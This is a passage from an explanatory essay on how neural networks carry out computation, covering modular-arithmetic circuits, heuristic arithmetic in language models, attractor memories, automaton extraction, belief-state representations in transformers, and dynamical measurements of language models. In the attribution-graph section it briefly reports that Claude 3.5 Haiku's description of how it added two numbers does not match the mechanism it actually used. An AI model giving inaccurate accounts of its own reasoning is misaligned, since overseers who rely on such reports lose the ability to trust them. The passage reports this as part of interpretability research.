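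3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct answer.
4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies.

The reason for using several frequencies is easier to see modulo 7. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4.

| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
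| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the correct answer scores only about 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With all three frequencies, it leads every other answer by 3.5, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. As with the rounding errors discussed earlier, the correct answer still scores highest as long as the error in each score is less than half the lead, or about 0.19 with one frequency and 1.75 with three.

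Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five had equal weight, the lead would be at least 2.4.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The cosine formula, when fitted to the network's scores, accounted for 95% of their variance. Replacing the scores with the formula's values reduced the network's error on the test pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. So the 5% of variance that the formula misses doesn't seem to help the network get the right answer.

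This example contains both kinds of description. "Add and take the remainder" is algorithmic, since it depends only on which numbers go in, while the circle is quantitative, since the scores depend on how far apart the angles are. The algorithmic description is true of the network only while the errors in the network's scores stay below half the lead, and neither quantity appears in the algorithm. We can check this here for all 12,769 inputs. A language model can have too many inputs to check, so proving something about it from the algorithm requires a separate bound on the errors.

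No single training step marks when the network began to follow the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular mechanism grew gradually, well before accuracy on the test pairs jumped. During that time the network also contained a memorised solution, whose contribution *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise that hampered the general algorithm. Accuracy jumped when *weight decay*, a part of training that shrinks the weights, removed the memorised solution.

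### Clocks, pizzas and logarithms

In "The Clock and the Pizza" (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later argued that networks learn modular addition in at least two ways. "On the geometry and topology of representations" (2025) defines both. A *clock* network adds the two angles, as described above. A *pizza* network adds the two points on the circle as vectors, which takes no multiplication, and works out the answer from their sum.

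The difference matters because the sum of two vectors is short when they point in nearly opposite directions. Take 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, which both equal 2 modulo 7. On a circle of radius 1 with $k = 1$, the vectors for 5 and 4 add up to one of length 1.80, but those for 6 and 3 to one of length only 0.45. If the scores shrink in proportion, the lead of 0.38 falls to 0.34 for the first sum and 0.08 for the second. A clock network has the same lead for both. The two networks give the same answers, so "add modulo 7" describes them equally well, but the pizza network is closer to making a mistake on some inputs than on others. (Using several frequencies helps here too, because two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.)

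Researchers disagree about how different the two kinds of network are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that both carry out the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found different circuits when the architecture or training settings changed, and proposes that they all implement one abstract algorithm. So whether two networks follow the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include in its description.

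*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle itself as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers.

For modular multiplication, researchers split the network's activity into frequencies, as they had for addition, but found all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and more obscure method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong set of frequencies. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 5, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 4 is $5^2$ and 6 is $5^3$, so 4 × 6 is $5^{2+3} = 5^5$, which is 3. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns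 out to be adding exponents on a circle.

This result shows that a network may follow an algorithm even when one analysis fails to find it. The change of variables is a good one because its list of exponents comes from number theory and would be the same for any network, whereas Sutter and colleagues' powerful maps were fitted to the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

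Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and the mechanisms researchers find in them are less orderly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) located the parts of several language models that contribute most to answering simple sums, and examined the neurons one by one. Many of the important neurons detect a simple pattern, such as an operand lying in a certain range, and make the matching answers more likely. No single neuron does the sum, but together these neurons account for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and argue that it is neither memorisation nor a general algorithm.

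In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published similar findings about its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method it calls *attribution graphs*. The researchers first train a replacement for the small networks in each layer. Instead of neurons, the replacement has millions of *features*, few of which are active at once and many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". For a single prompt, they then hold the attention weights fixed and add a correction for the replacement's errors, so that they can calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove the weak connections to get a diagram of the main steps, then test the diagram by changing features in the original model.

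For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One approximates the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the model is asked how it got the answer, however, its output describes the school method of carrying the 1.

This mechanism also depends on a margin. In a simplified version, the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. If the correct answer is 95, any estimate within 5 of it, such as 92, gives 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85. Describing the model as "adding two-digit numbers" leaves out this condition.

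Anthropic's researchers say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs include correction terms that have no interpretation, and because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs don't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show that the model used a mechanism on that prompt, but it can't rule out that the model has another mechanism for different prompts.

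Not all the evidence from larger models favors heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that some of these models also represent numbers with sines and cosines. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same process, since a periodic feature such as "ends in 5" can serve as one of the heuristics.

### Is training a search for programs?

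In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) argues that algorithms like the one for modular addition are typical of what neural networks learn. On his view, deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. He presents this as a hypothesis that many researchers share but few have written down.

Besides modular addition, his main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues traced a unit that detects dog heads back to units that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses its edge detectors for many purposes at once, much as a program reuses a subroutine.

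His indirect evidence concerns *generalisation*, the ability to handle examples that were not in the training data. A standard image network can memorise a training set with randomly assigned labels, but it then does terribly on new images. The same network trained on the real labels does well on new images. Its capacity to memorise therefore can't explain why it generalises in only one case. If training favours simple programs, that would explain the difference, because a short program exists for the real labels but not for the random ones. This evidence is suggestive, but it also fits accounts in which training favours simple solutions that aren't programs.

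Furman uses "program" broadly, to mean something built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The values can be continuous, as in an analog computer, so many of his programs would be quantitative systems by van Gelder's definition. Even if the hypothesis is correct, an algorithmic description with discrete states may not suit most networks.

Most networks look messy inside, but they may still follow programs in a form that our tools don't reveal. Furman defends this possibility with the example of a microprocessor that runs Atari games. If neuroscientists measured and disabled its transistors one at a time, they would find each transistor involved in many unrelated tasks and would fail to discover the program the chip runs.

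The reply is fair, and modular multiplication is a good example of a hidden program that researchers later found. But the reply also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Sutter and colleagues showed that if we allow a sufficiently elaborate translation, we can find any program in any network, even an untrained one. Furman's claim therefore needs some limit on which translations are allowed.

Furman also recognises that a lookup table and the circular method can give the same answers to every sum modulo 113, yet we would call them different programs. A program must therefore depend somehow on the weights as well as the inputs and outputs. But we can change one set of weights into the other in tiny steps, and the network's behaviour changes smoothly along the way. He sees no natural point where one program ends and the other begins, and thinks the hypothesis needs a mathematical theory of programs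 in a continuous space, which doesn't exist yet.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, expect networks to contain something less tidy, "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". They are mainly concerned with what this means for safety. Two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers differently, and may then behave differently on new inputs. For example, a modular addition network gets every training pair right both before and after grokking, but it can add other pairs only after grokking. They conclude that ordinary testing can't provide enough assurance for a widely used system, and that researchers also need to study the structure inside it.

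They also give a reason why training might favour the wrong structure. In a form of statistical learning that is easier to analyse than gradient descent, the preference for a solution depends approximately on

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell$ is the solution's average error and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower total wins. Suppose that a simple but harmful solution has an error 0.01 higher than the intended one, and a complexity 10 lower. The simple solution is then preferred until there are about 9,100 examples, even though the intended solution fits the data better. Gradient descent need not follow this formula, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that the theory behind it has been a useful guide in recent experiments on how structure develops in real networks.

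## How can continuous activity behave like discrete states?

Engineers design memory chips so that their voltages settle into clear 0s and 1s, but nobody designs the activations of a trained network to do this. The activations can still behave like discrete states if the network has attractors, because activations that start in the same basin of attraction become nearly identical after a few steps.

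### A memory with one unit

Take the one-unit network described earlier, with its weight set to 2, and add an input $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(2x_t + u_t)$$

Without input, its attractors are near 0.957 and −0.957, and their basins meet at 0. We can therefore read a positive state as a stored 1 and a negative state as a stored 0.

Suppose the network holds a 1 and receives an input of −1 for two or three steps, followed by no input.

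| Step | State, with −1 for two steps | State, with −1 for three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −0.55 |
| 6 | 0.95 | −0.80 |

After two steps the state is still positive, so it returns to the upper attractor and the stored bit doesn't change. The third step pushes the state below zero, and it then falls to the lower attractor without further input.

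A weaker input can also erase the bit if it lasts, because a constant input moves the fixed points. At $u = -0.5$ the upper attractor has dropped to about 0.80, and the edge of its basin has risen from 0 to about 0.59. If the input becomes more negative, the two meet and disappear. An attractor has a slope below 1, so that small differences shrink, and the basin's edge has a slope above 1, so the slope where they meet must be exactly 1:

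$$2(1 - x^2) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; x \approx 0.707, \qquad u = \operatorname{artanh}(x) - 2x \approx -0.533$$

Under a constant input below −0.533, the network has no upper attractor and eventually loses a stored 1. At −0.55, for example, the state moves slowly past where the attractor used to be and crosses zero only after about 25 steps, so the bit would still appear intact at the end of a 20-step test.

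"It stores one bit" is an algorithmic description. It has two states, HIGH and LOW, and a table in which one kind of input sets HIGH, another sets LOW, and a third leaves the state unchanged. This description fails for some inputs. Suppose a network holding a 1 receives an input of −1 for two steps, then a pause, then −1 for two more steps. The bit survives if the pause lasts two steps but flips if it lasts only one. The network's state is positive throughout the pause in both cases, so a table that records only HIGH or LOW can't predict the different outcomes.

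The description is exactly true under these conditions:

- Every write is an input of +1 or −1 that lasts at least four steps.
- Every input between writes lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
- We read the sign of the state only after a write has finished.

Four steps of −1 bring the state to −0.79 or below from any starting point, and inputs of at most 0.5 can't make it positive again. As long as these conditions hold, the sign provably matches the last write, however long the input sequence is. Within these limits, the two-state table is the most compact accurate rule, and the names HIGH and LOW are arbitrary. But the limits come from the equation and can't be worked out from the table.

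### Extracting machines from networks

We know where to divide the state space of the one-unit memory, but in a trained network with many units, researchers have to find the divisions. Since around 1990, they have usually tried to do this by training a recurrent network to recognise a *formal language*, a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings with an odd number of 1s. They then look for a finite-state machine inside the network.

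Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues divided each unit's range into equal intervals, which split the state space into boxes. They ran strings through the network, recorded which box each symbol led to, and merged boxes that were equivalent for the task. This produced a table that a person could check by hand.

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) objects that such methods can return illusory machines, and attributes these to discrete measurement and sensitivity to initial conditions. A simple system shows the problem with measurement. Its value starts at 0, and each step adds 0.27 and drops the whole part. If an observer records only which quarter of the range the value is in, the first thirteen readings are 1, 2, 3, 4 three times and then 1 again, so the observer would extract a machine with four states in a cycle. But the next value is 0.51, which gives a reading of 3 where the machine predicts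 2. The four states came from dividing the range into quarters. An observer who used thirds would not have seen a cycle, since the readings would begin 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3.

Under the chaotic doubling rule, two values in the same box soon land in different boxes, however small the boxes are. Values in a box that covers an eighth of the range spread over the whole range in three steps, so the box alone doesn't determine what comes later.

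Kolen's objection is right about boxes that an observer chooses for convenience, but it doesn't rule out extracted machines that reflect a network's own structure. In 1996 Mike Casey proved that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mirror the states of the smallest machine for that computation. Such a network therefore has divisions to find. A researcher can test a proposed division by nudging the state within a region and checking that the later readings stay the same. In the one-unit memory without input, the division at zero passes because it is the edge of a basin. The division into quarters fails because 0.20 and 0.24 lie in the same quarter but move in one step to 0.47 and 0.51, which lie in different quarters.

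Later methods rely less on boxes. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns a machine from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, and the network's classification of the string gives the answer. The second is whether the proposed machine is correct, which is harder to answer because nobody can compare the machine with the network on every string. The method instead compares the machine with a coarse, finite version of the network's state space, and runs the network on a string when the two disagree about it. If the machine was wrong, L\* revises it, and if the coarse version was wrong, the method divides it more finely.

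L\* puts two strings in the same state when the network gives the same output for both with every continuation tested so far. The states therefore depend on the network's outputs rather than on how someone divided up its continuous activity, which answers much of Kolen's objection. The extracted automaton can still differ from the network on untested strings.

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) started with a separate state for every string in a sample, then merged states whose strings the network treated alike. They recovered faithful automata from networks trained on all the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. Extraction worked better when training continued after the network already classified its strings perfectly, and they found that the extra training compressed the network's state space. So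 the discrete description can become more accurate during training while the network's answers stay the same.

Some networks have no equivalent finite-state machine to extract. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, accept that recurrent networks can reliably represent a machine's states as regions, but show that networks can also learn languages that no finite-state machine can handle. Such a network, like Pollack's counting device, uses the movement of its activations rather than the regions where they settle. An extraction method might return a machine that is right for short strings but generalises to longer ones differently from the network.

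### A line that stores an amount

To judge whether a restaurant review is favourable, a reader has to remember how favourable it has been so far, which takes more than one bit. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues examined recurrent networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. Watching the units one by one revealed little, so they used Sussillo and Barak's 2013 method for finding fixed points of the network's whole state.

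1. Measure how far a state $h$ would move in one step without input:

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\|h - F(h, 0)\|^2$$

Here $F$ is the network's update rule and $N$ is the number of units.

2. Start from a state that the network visits while reading reviews, and adjust $h$ by gradient descent until $q$ is below $10^{-8}$. The weights stay fixed. Repeating this from many starting points gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each network.
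3. Near a fixed point $h^*$, replace the network with a linear approximation:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + K x_t$$

The matrix $J$ gives the effect of the previous state, and $K$ gives the effect of the new word $x_t$.

4. Find the directions in which $J$ simply multiplies a difference by some number $\lambda$, its *eigenvalue*. The difference then fades with a time constant of

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

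words. For $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 1.4 words, and for $\lambda = 0.999$ it is about 1,000.

The fixed points lay along a curve. At each one, differences faded quickly in most directions, but along the curve the time constant was around 1,000 words. The average review in one of the datasets had about 175 words, so the first word's effect along the curve would still have about 84% of its strength at the end of such a review. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network's final judgement depended on where along the curve the state ended up. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this structure an approximate *line attractor* and found it in nearly all the networks they trained, across four architectures and three sets of reviews.

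In algorithmic terms, these networks mostly count positive and negative words. This memory is less reliable than the one-unit memory because the count is a graded quantity. A line attractor corrects errors that push the state off the line, but errors along the line persist because they change the state in the same way as evidence.

The account also has gaps. The linear approximation was off by about 10% after one step, and the errors accumulated over many steps until it classified reviews much worse than the network did. The approximation explains what one word does near one fixed point, but it can't replace the network. Counting also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". The researchers suspected an undiscovered mechanism for negation, on the grounds that the more elaborate networks beat a simple word-counting model by a few percentage points. Their results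 only partly support this. Those networks led by 1.7 to 2.5 points on Yelp reviews, but the word-counting model beat every network on IMDB film reviews.

A follow-up paper, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), studied negation with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor. It also had directions in which the effect of "extremely" or "not" faded over time, so a modifier can temporarily change how the network treats the words that follow.

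*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends this picture to more than two categories. It reports that networks that sort texts into $N$ categories have attractors that form a simplex of $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. $N-1$ dimensions are enough because the best guess depends only on differences in evidence between categories, so it stays the same if the evidence for every category rises equally.

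All of this work depends on applying the same update rule repeatedly, which a transformer's forward pass doesn't do. Researchers do speak of attractors in generated text, such as a phrase that a model keeps repeating. But Farid points out that the growing context never returns to an earlier state, so "attractor" can apply only to the most recent tokens.

### Predicting the shape of a network's beliefs

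Computational mechanics, a different line of work, starts from the data. Since Crutchfield's exchange with van Gelder in 1998, it has produced testable predictions about transformers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers explains its guiding idea that a predictor should treat two pasts as the same if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

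The theory describes the source of the data as a *hidden Markov model*, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the machine's state from them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit". Its three hidden states correspond to whether a 0, a 1 or a random digit comes next. An observer who starts reading partway through the sequence assigns a probability to each state and revises these probabilities with every digit. The three probabilities are the observer's *belief state*.

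| Digits seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if $\eta$ is the row of probabilities, seeing the symbol $x$ changes it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

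The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The next digit is equally uncertain after "10" and after "01", but the beliefs differ. After "01", the digit after that must be 0, while after "10" it is 1 three times out of four. A predictor that kept only the next digit's probabilities would make avoidable mistakes one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a transformer to represent the whole belief state, even though training rewards it only for predicting the next token.

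Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For the source above, the beliefs occupy only a few points. Another source, called Mess3, also has three hidden states, but its symbols never reveal for certain which one it is in. Each symbol maps the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and each later symbol does the same to the previous copy, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers could calculate this fractal without looking at a network, and it is intricate enough that a network's activity would be unlikely to match it by chance.

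They trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream for each input. Then they fitted a linear regression from these activations $a_i$ to the calculated beliefs $b_i$:

$$\min_{W,\,c}\;\sum_i \|b_i - (W a_i + c)\|^2$$

The fitted points reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern appeared gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The shuffled beliefs still formed the same fractal, so the collapse shows that the regression had not imposed that shape on the activations, as the powerful alignment maps described earlier could have.

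Mess3 can't show that the network represents more than next-token probabilities, because the distances between its belief states match the distances between their next-token probabilities. Another experiment used a source that has 36 belief states and emits two random bits followed by their XOR. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances within the network's representation, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The beliefs were represented in the activations of all the layers together, but not in any single layer. The final layer can discard differences that don't affect the next token.

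In this account, the symbols and the source's hidden states are discrete, while beliefs are quantities. Distances between beliefs meet van Gelder's requirement for an independent metric because they come from the source, not from the network's behaviour. With only 36 beliefs, we could name each one and write a finite table of how each symbol changes it. The Mess3 beliefs would need an infinite table, and the update formula is far more compact. So whether an algorithmic description suits an ideal predictor can depend on the data it predicts.

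### From beliefs to mechanisms

Finding beliefs in the activations doesn't show how the network computes them or whether it uses them. The update formula works through the symbols one at a time, whereas attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 computes something close to

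$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The network starts from the belief about $S_d$ without any evidence and adds a separate correction for each token. In one version of Mess3, a token's weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back. The result after attention is a different fractal from the one the theory predicts for ideal beliefs, and the small network that follows turns the first into the second. Piotrowski and colleagues used the theory to derive the attention weights and the vectors that attention adds, and both closely matched the trained model. This mechanism is a fixed procedure whose steps act on quantities.

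Beliefs about many things at once could need an enormous number of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent sources into a single stream of tokens. Each source needs three numbers, so one belief about all the combinations has $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs less accurate because the observer can't tell whether a token reflects all five sources or none. The transformers still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and with heavier noise they later used more. Recurrent networks gave similar but less clear results.

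In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer uses such beliefs. They trained it on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other, and found a separate belief about each agent. They then overwrote the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. If the network relied entirely on this belief, its predictions would now match those of an ideal observer with the new belief. The intervention closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and the ideal observer's. This is much better evidence than a regression alone, although the same method could not effectively steer beliefs about some other sources.

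Whether beliefs can be kept separate also depends on what the network observes. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions in another pair, the ideal observer could no longer track the agents separately, so it needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers' activations also spread over more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16.

All these experiments used small networks and artificial data, so the researchers knew which beliefs to look for. Nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for ordinary text, and representing all of them would take far more dimensions than a residual stream has. If large language models represent beliefs this way, they must compress them, and researchers do not yet know what the compression leaves out.

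## What have dynamical measurements shown about language models?

Researchers who study language models as dynamical systems often report finding attractors or chaos. Both terms have exact meanings for a system that follows one rule indefinitely, which a language model doesn't quite do. Applying either term to a language model therefore requires saying what evidence would justify it.

### What do "attractor" and "chaos" require?

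To show that a set of states is an attractor, a researcher has to define the state and the rule that changes it, then push the system slightly off the set and check that it returns. Showing that many runs end in the same place isn't enough. For example, most formal letters end with "Yours sincerely", but a writer who leaves the phrase out isn't drawn back to it.

Chaos requires nearby states to keep separating, on average, over the long run, so sensitivity to small differences isn't enough. In the one-unit network with a weight of 2, trajectories that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end near 0.96 and −0.96. Their difference roughly doubles at each of the first few steps, so measuring only those steps would give a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.69, the same as for the chaotic doubling rule. But the two starting points lie on opposite sides of a basin's edge, and both trajectories then settle down.

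Researchers testing for chaos also have to rule out random sampling as the cause of differing outputs. Two runs at temperature 1 produce different texts because the program draws different random numbers, which would happen even if the model were not chaotic.

Strictly speaking, neither word applies to a forward pass, which is too short, or to a growing context, which never returns to an earlier state. If the program drops the oldest tokens once the context is full, there are finitely many possible contexts, so at temperature zero the text must eventually repeat and can't be chaotic either, though the cycle could be far too long for anyone to observe. Researchers therefore use finite-time versions of both ideas, some much closer to the originals than others.

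### Do tokens gather into clusters?

The most developed mathematics concerns attention. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat tokens as particles that attract one another, with the same weights at every depth. In the simplest version of the theory, the particles lie on a sphere, which stands in for the normalisation in a real transformer. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and a parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours those that are already close. For two tokens on a circle, separated by an angle $\delta$, the rule reduces to

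$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -\frac{2\sin\delta}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\delta)}}$$

The right-hand side is negative for any angle between 0° and 180°, so the tokens always end up together. How long this takes depends on $\beta$, as these speeds of approach show (in radians per unit of time):

| $\beta$ | Tokens 10° apart | Tokens 90° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.00025 |

At $\beta = 9$, tokens at right angles to each other move together about 4,000 times more slowly than at $\beta = 0$, while close neighbours are hardly affected. With many tokens, neighbours therefore form clusters quickly, and the clusters stay apart for a very long time before they merge. Such a long-lived but temporary state is called *metastable*.

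Geshkovski and colleagues proved that tokens cluster as time goes to infinity, and that the kind of cluster depends on the matrix that determines what tokens pass to each other. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) identifies the settings in which collapse into a single cluster can be proved. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) proves that several clusters can persist for a long time before that collapse, and *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) analyses how the first ones form. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) covers the case used in language models, where tokens attend only to earlier ones. In its simulation, 200 tokens had gathered into seven clusters by time 150 and had barely moved by time 500, although a theorem guarantees that they eventually merge into one.

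In this theory, attractors have been proved to exist only for idealised attention with unlimited depth. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, shows that common normalisation methods change how fast the vectors contract. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) finds that attention can also keep moving in recurrent patterns when the assumptions of one of its theorems fail.

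Farid compared the theory with GPT-2. For 20 prompts he scaled every token's vector to length 1, averaged them, and measured the length of the average, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they cancel out. With random weights, this number rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. So the theory describes GPT-2 before training better than after it, perhaps because it leaves out the learned weight matrices and the small networks between attention steps. We also can't tell from a single average whether the trained model's tokens form several clusters.

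### Do layers stretch small differences?

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures how much a fixed number of steps stretches a tiny difference. For $K$ layers it is

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\ln\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the factor by which the $K$ layers together stretch a difference in the worst possible direction. Farid calculated such exponents for two small Pythia models at several stages of training, using eight prompts of 16 tokens. The figures for single layers leave out the general growth of the vectors from layer to layer.

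| Model | Average for single layers, before and after training | All layers together, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.87 → about 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 → 2.17 | 0.45 → 0.58 |

Training made each layer much more sensitive, but the whole stack only slightly more sensitive. This is possible because layers can stretch differences along different directions. If one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite, the two layers together leave every difference unchanged. An exponent of 0.58 per layer still multiplies the worst-case difference by about 1,000 over twelve layers, though part of that increase is the growth of the vectors themselves.

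*Chaos in reason* tracked small random changes to a token in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. The resulting differences grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. The same pattern appeared in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. In the middle layers, the final difference was almost exactly proportional to the initial one. Any smooth function behaves like this for small enough changes, so the result measures sensitivity and is not a sign of chaos.

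Such measurements are still useful for robustness claims. Farid cites work by Storm and colleagues on simple classifiers, where narrow ridges of high exponents separated one class of inputs from another. A high exponent there means that a small change to the input could alter its classification.

*Recurrent-depth* models are a partial exception to the limit on depth. They apply the same block of layers to a hidden state many times before they answer, so it makes sense to ask where repeated steps would lead. Researchers can watch the hidden state settle or move around an orbit. Farid lists as open problems whether these models have periodic orbits and whether such orbits contribute to the computation. A settled state would be an attractor if the model returned to it after a nudge, which is easy to apply because the rule is the same at every step.

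### Topics and regimes inside the network

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) uses "attractor" in a different sense, to mean the average vector for a topic. Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. By layer 24, prompts about the same world had similar vectors even when they shared almost no keywords. This happened at layer 19 for programming languages and at layer 27 for natural languages. When Chytas and Singh converted the average for *The Lord of the Rings* into tokens, the top ones included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", although the prompts mentioned neither.

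They suggest that the layers act like a single map that shrinks distances each time it is applied. To support this, they fitted one such map per topic so that applying it repeatedly would carry the vectors from layer 0 to layer 24. The fit is weak evidence, because a map between vectors of this size can have millions of parameters and the researchers required it to shrink distances from the start. A simpler explanation is that the network recognises the topic and represents it, as a classifier would. Nudging a vector at an early layer and checking whether later layers bring it back could separate the two explanations. *Chaos in reason* reports that differences grow in early layers, which counts against layers shrinking distances in general, though it studied other models.

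"Attractor" is an analogy here, but the clustering is real, and its practical usefulness doesn't depend on who is right. Chytas and Singh used a test where a model must withhold facts about certain fictional authors, and blocked any answer whose vector was too similar to an author's average vector. On the easiest version, the overlap between the model's answers and the forbidden ones fell from 97.67 to 0.48 out of 100, while the model's usefulness score on other questions stayed at 62.67. On the hardest version, the overlap was 19.54.

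Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, looked for differences over time instead of between topics. They recorded activations in GPT-2-medium while it generated 256 tokens, 15 times in each of five conditions: prompts that call for reasoning, prompts that ask for repetition, very high temperature, and two kinds of damage to the last layers. They combined two measures from brain research into one score: how long fluctuations stay correlated, and how much the synchrony between channels varies. The reasoning prompts scored highest.

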